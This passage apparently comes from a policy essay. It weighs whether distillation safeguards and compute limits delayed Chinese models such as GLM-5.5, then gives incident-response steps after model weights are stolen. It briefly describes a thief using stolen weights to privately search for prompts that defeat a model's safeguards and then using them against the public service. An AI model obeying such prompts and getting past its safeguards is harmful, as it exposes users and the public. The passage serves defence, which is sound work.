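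The two causes also interact. Suppose safeguards alone would have delayed GLM-5.5 by one month and computing limits alone by one month, but together they delay it by four. The extra two months arise because Zhipu, with fewer answers from American models, has to generate more training data on its own chips, which are already scarce. Nobody can sensibly assign those two months to one cause or the other, or observe how long Zhipu would have taken under only one of the restrictions.

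Comparing developers would be more informative. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas datacentres with advanced NVIDIA chips than other Chinese developers do. If the computing rule is the main cause, Moonshot's and Alibaba's flagship models should slip more in 2027 than Zhipu's and DeepSeek's. If all four slip by similar amounts, a shared cause, such as safeguards, becomes more likely. The test is imperfect because the companies also depended on distillation to different degrees. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

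The unnamed sources may be right and may have inside knowledge, but a late developer has a reason to blame foreign restrictions, and American companies have a reason to welcome the claim that their safeguards work. For now, the report supports only the conclusion that the restrictions probably made at least one developer's work harder, without showing how many months of delay they caused.

### After a confirmed weight leak

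If a developer confirms that someone has copied its weights, it should first stop any transfer still under way. It should isolate the affected site, revoke the decryption keys and passwords the site used, and save the logs before anyone wipes the machines. Revoking keys works only if the thief's copy is encrypted and the thief hasn't obtained the key. Speed matters most where a limit on outbound data has slowed the theft, because a thief with only half the weights doesn't have a working model.

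The developer should then notify every host, customer and tester that holds the same model, since their sites may have the same weakness. Each should check its access logs and change its credentials. Cloud companies and model repositories also need to be able to recognise the leaked file, even after fine-tuning, so the developer should give them a way to compare weights and run the comparison for any that can't do it themselves. None of these companies needs another copy of the secret weights to help.

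Governments can do things that a developer can't, such as seizing machines, warning allies or asking a foreign state to act. The developer should tell them about a theft early, even if it doesn't know who was responsible. Governments should avoid naming a culprit just because the stolen file passed through a server in a particular country.

After that, investigators and hosts can look for large deployments. Investigators can test new public services with secret probes, and hosts can look for customers who suddenly rent many accelerators without a plausible reason. These checks would catch a company that sold the model to thousands of users much more easily than an intelligence agency that ran it on 16 chips. Hosts should ask the customer for an explanation before shutting anything down, because an honest start-up with a new product may also suddenly need many accelerators.

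The developer also has to protect people who still use the original model. Someone with the weights can privately search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use them on the public service. The developer should strengthen the filters outside the model and consider retiring the model sooner than planned. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, giving trusted maintainers early access to the original would help them fix the flaws before the thief can exploit them.

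Publishing the leaked weights would destroy most of their resale value, but it would also give them to everyone the thief hadn't reached. That could be reasonable for an old model the developer was about to publish anyway, though it would make the leak much worse if the developer had kept the model private because it was dangerous.
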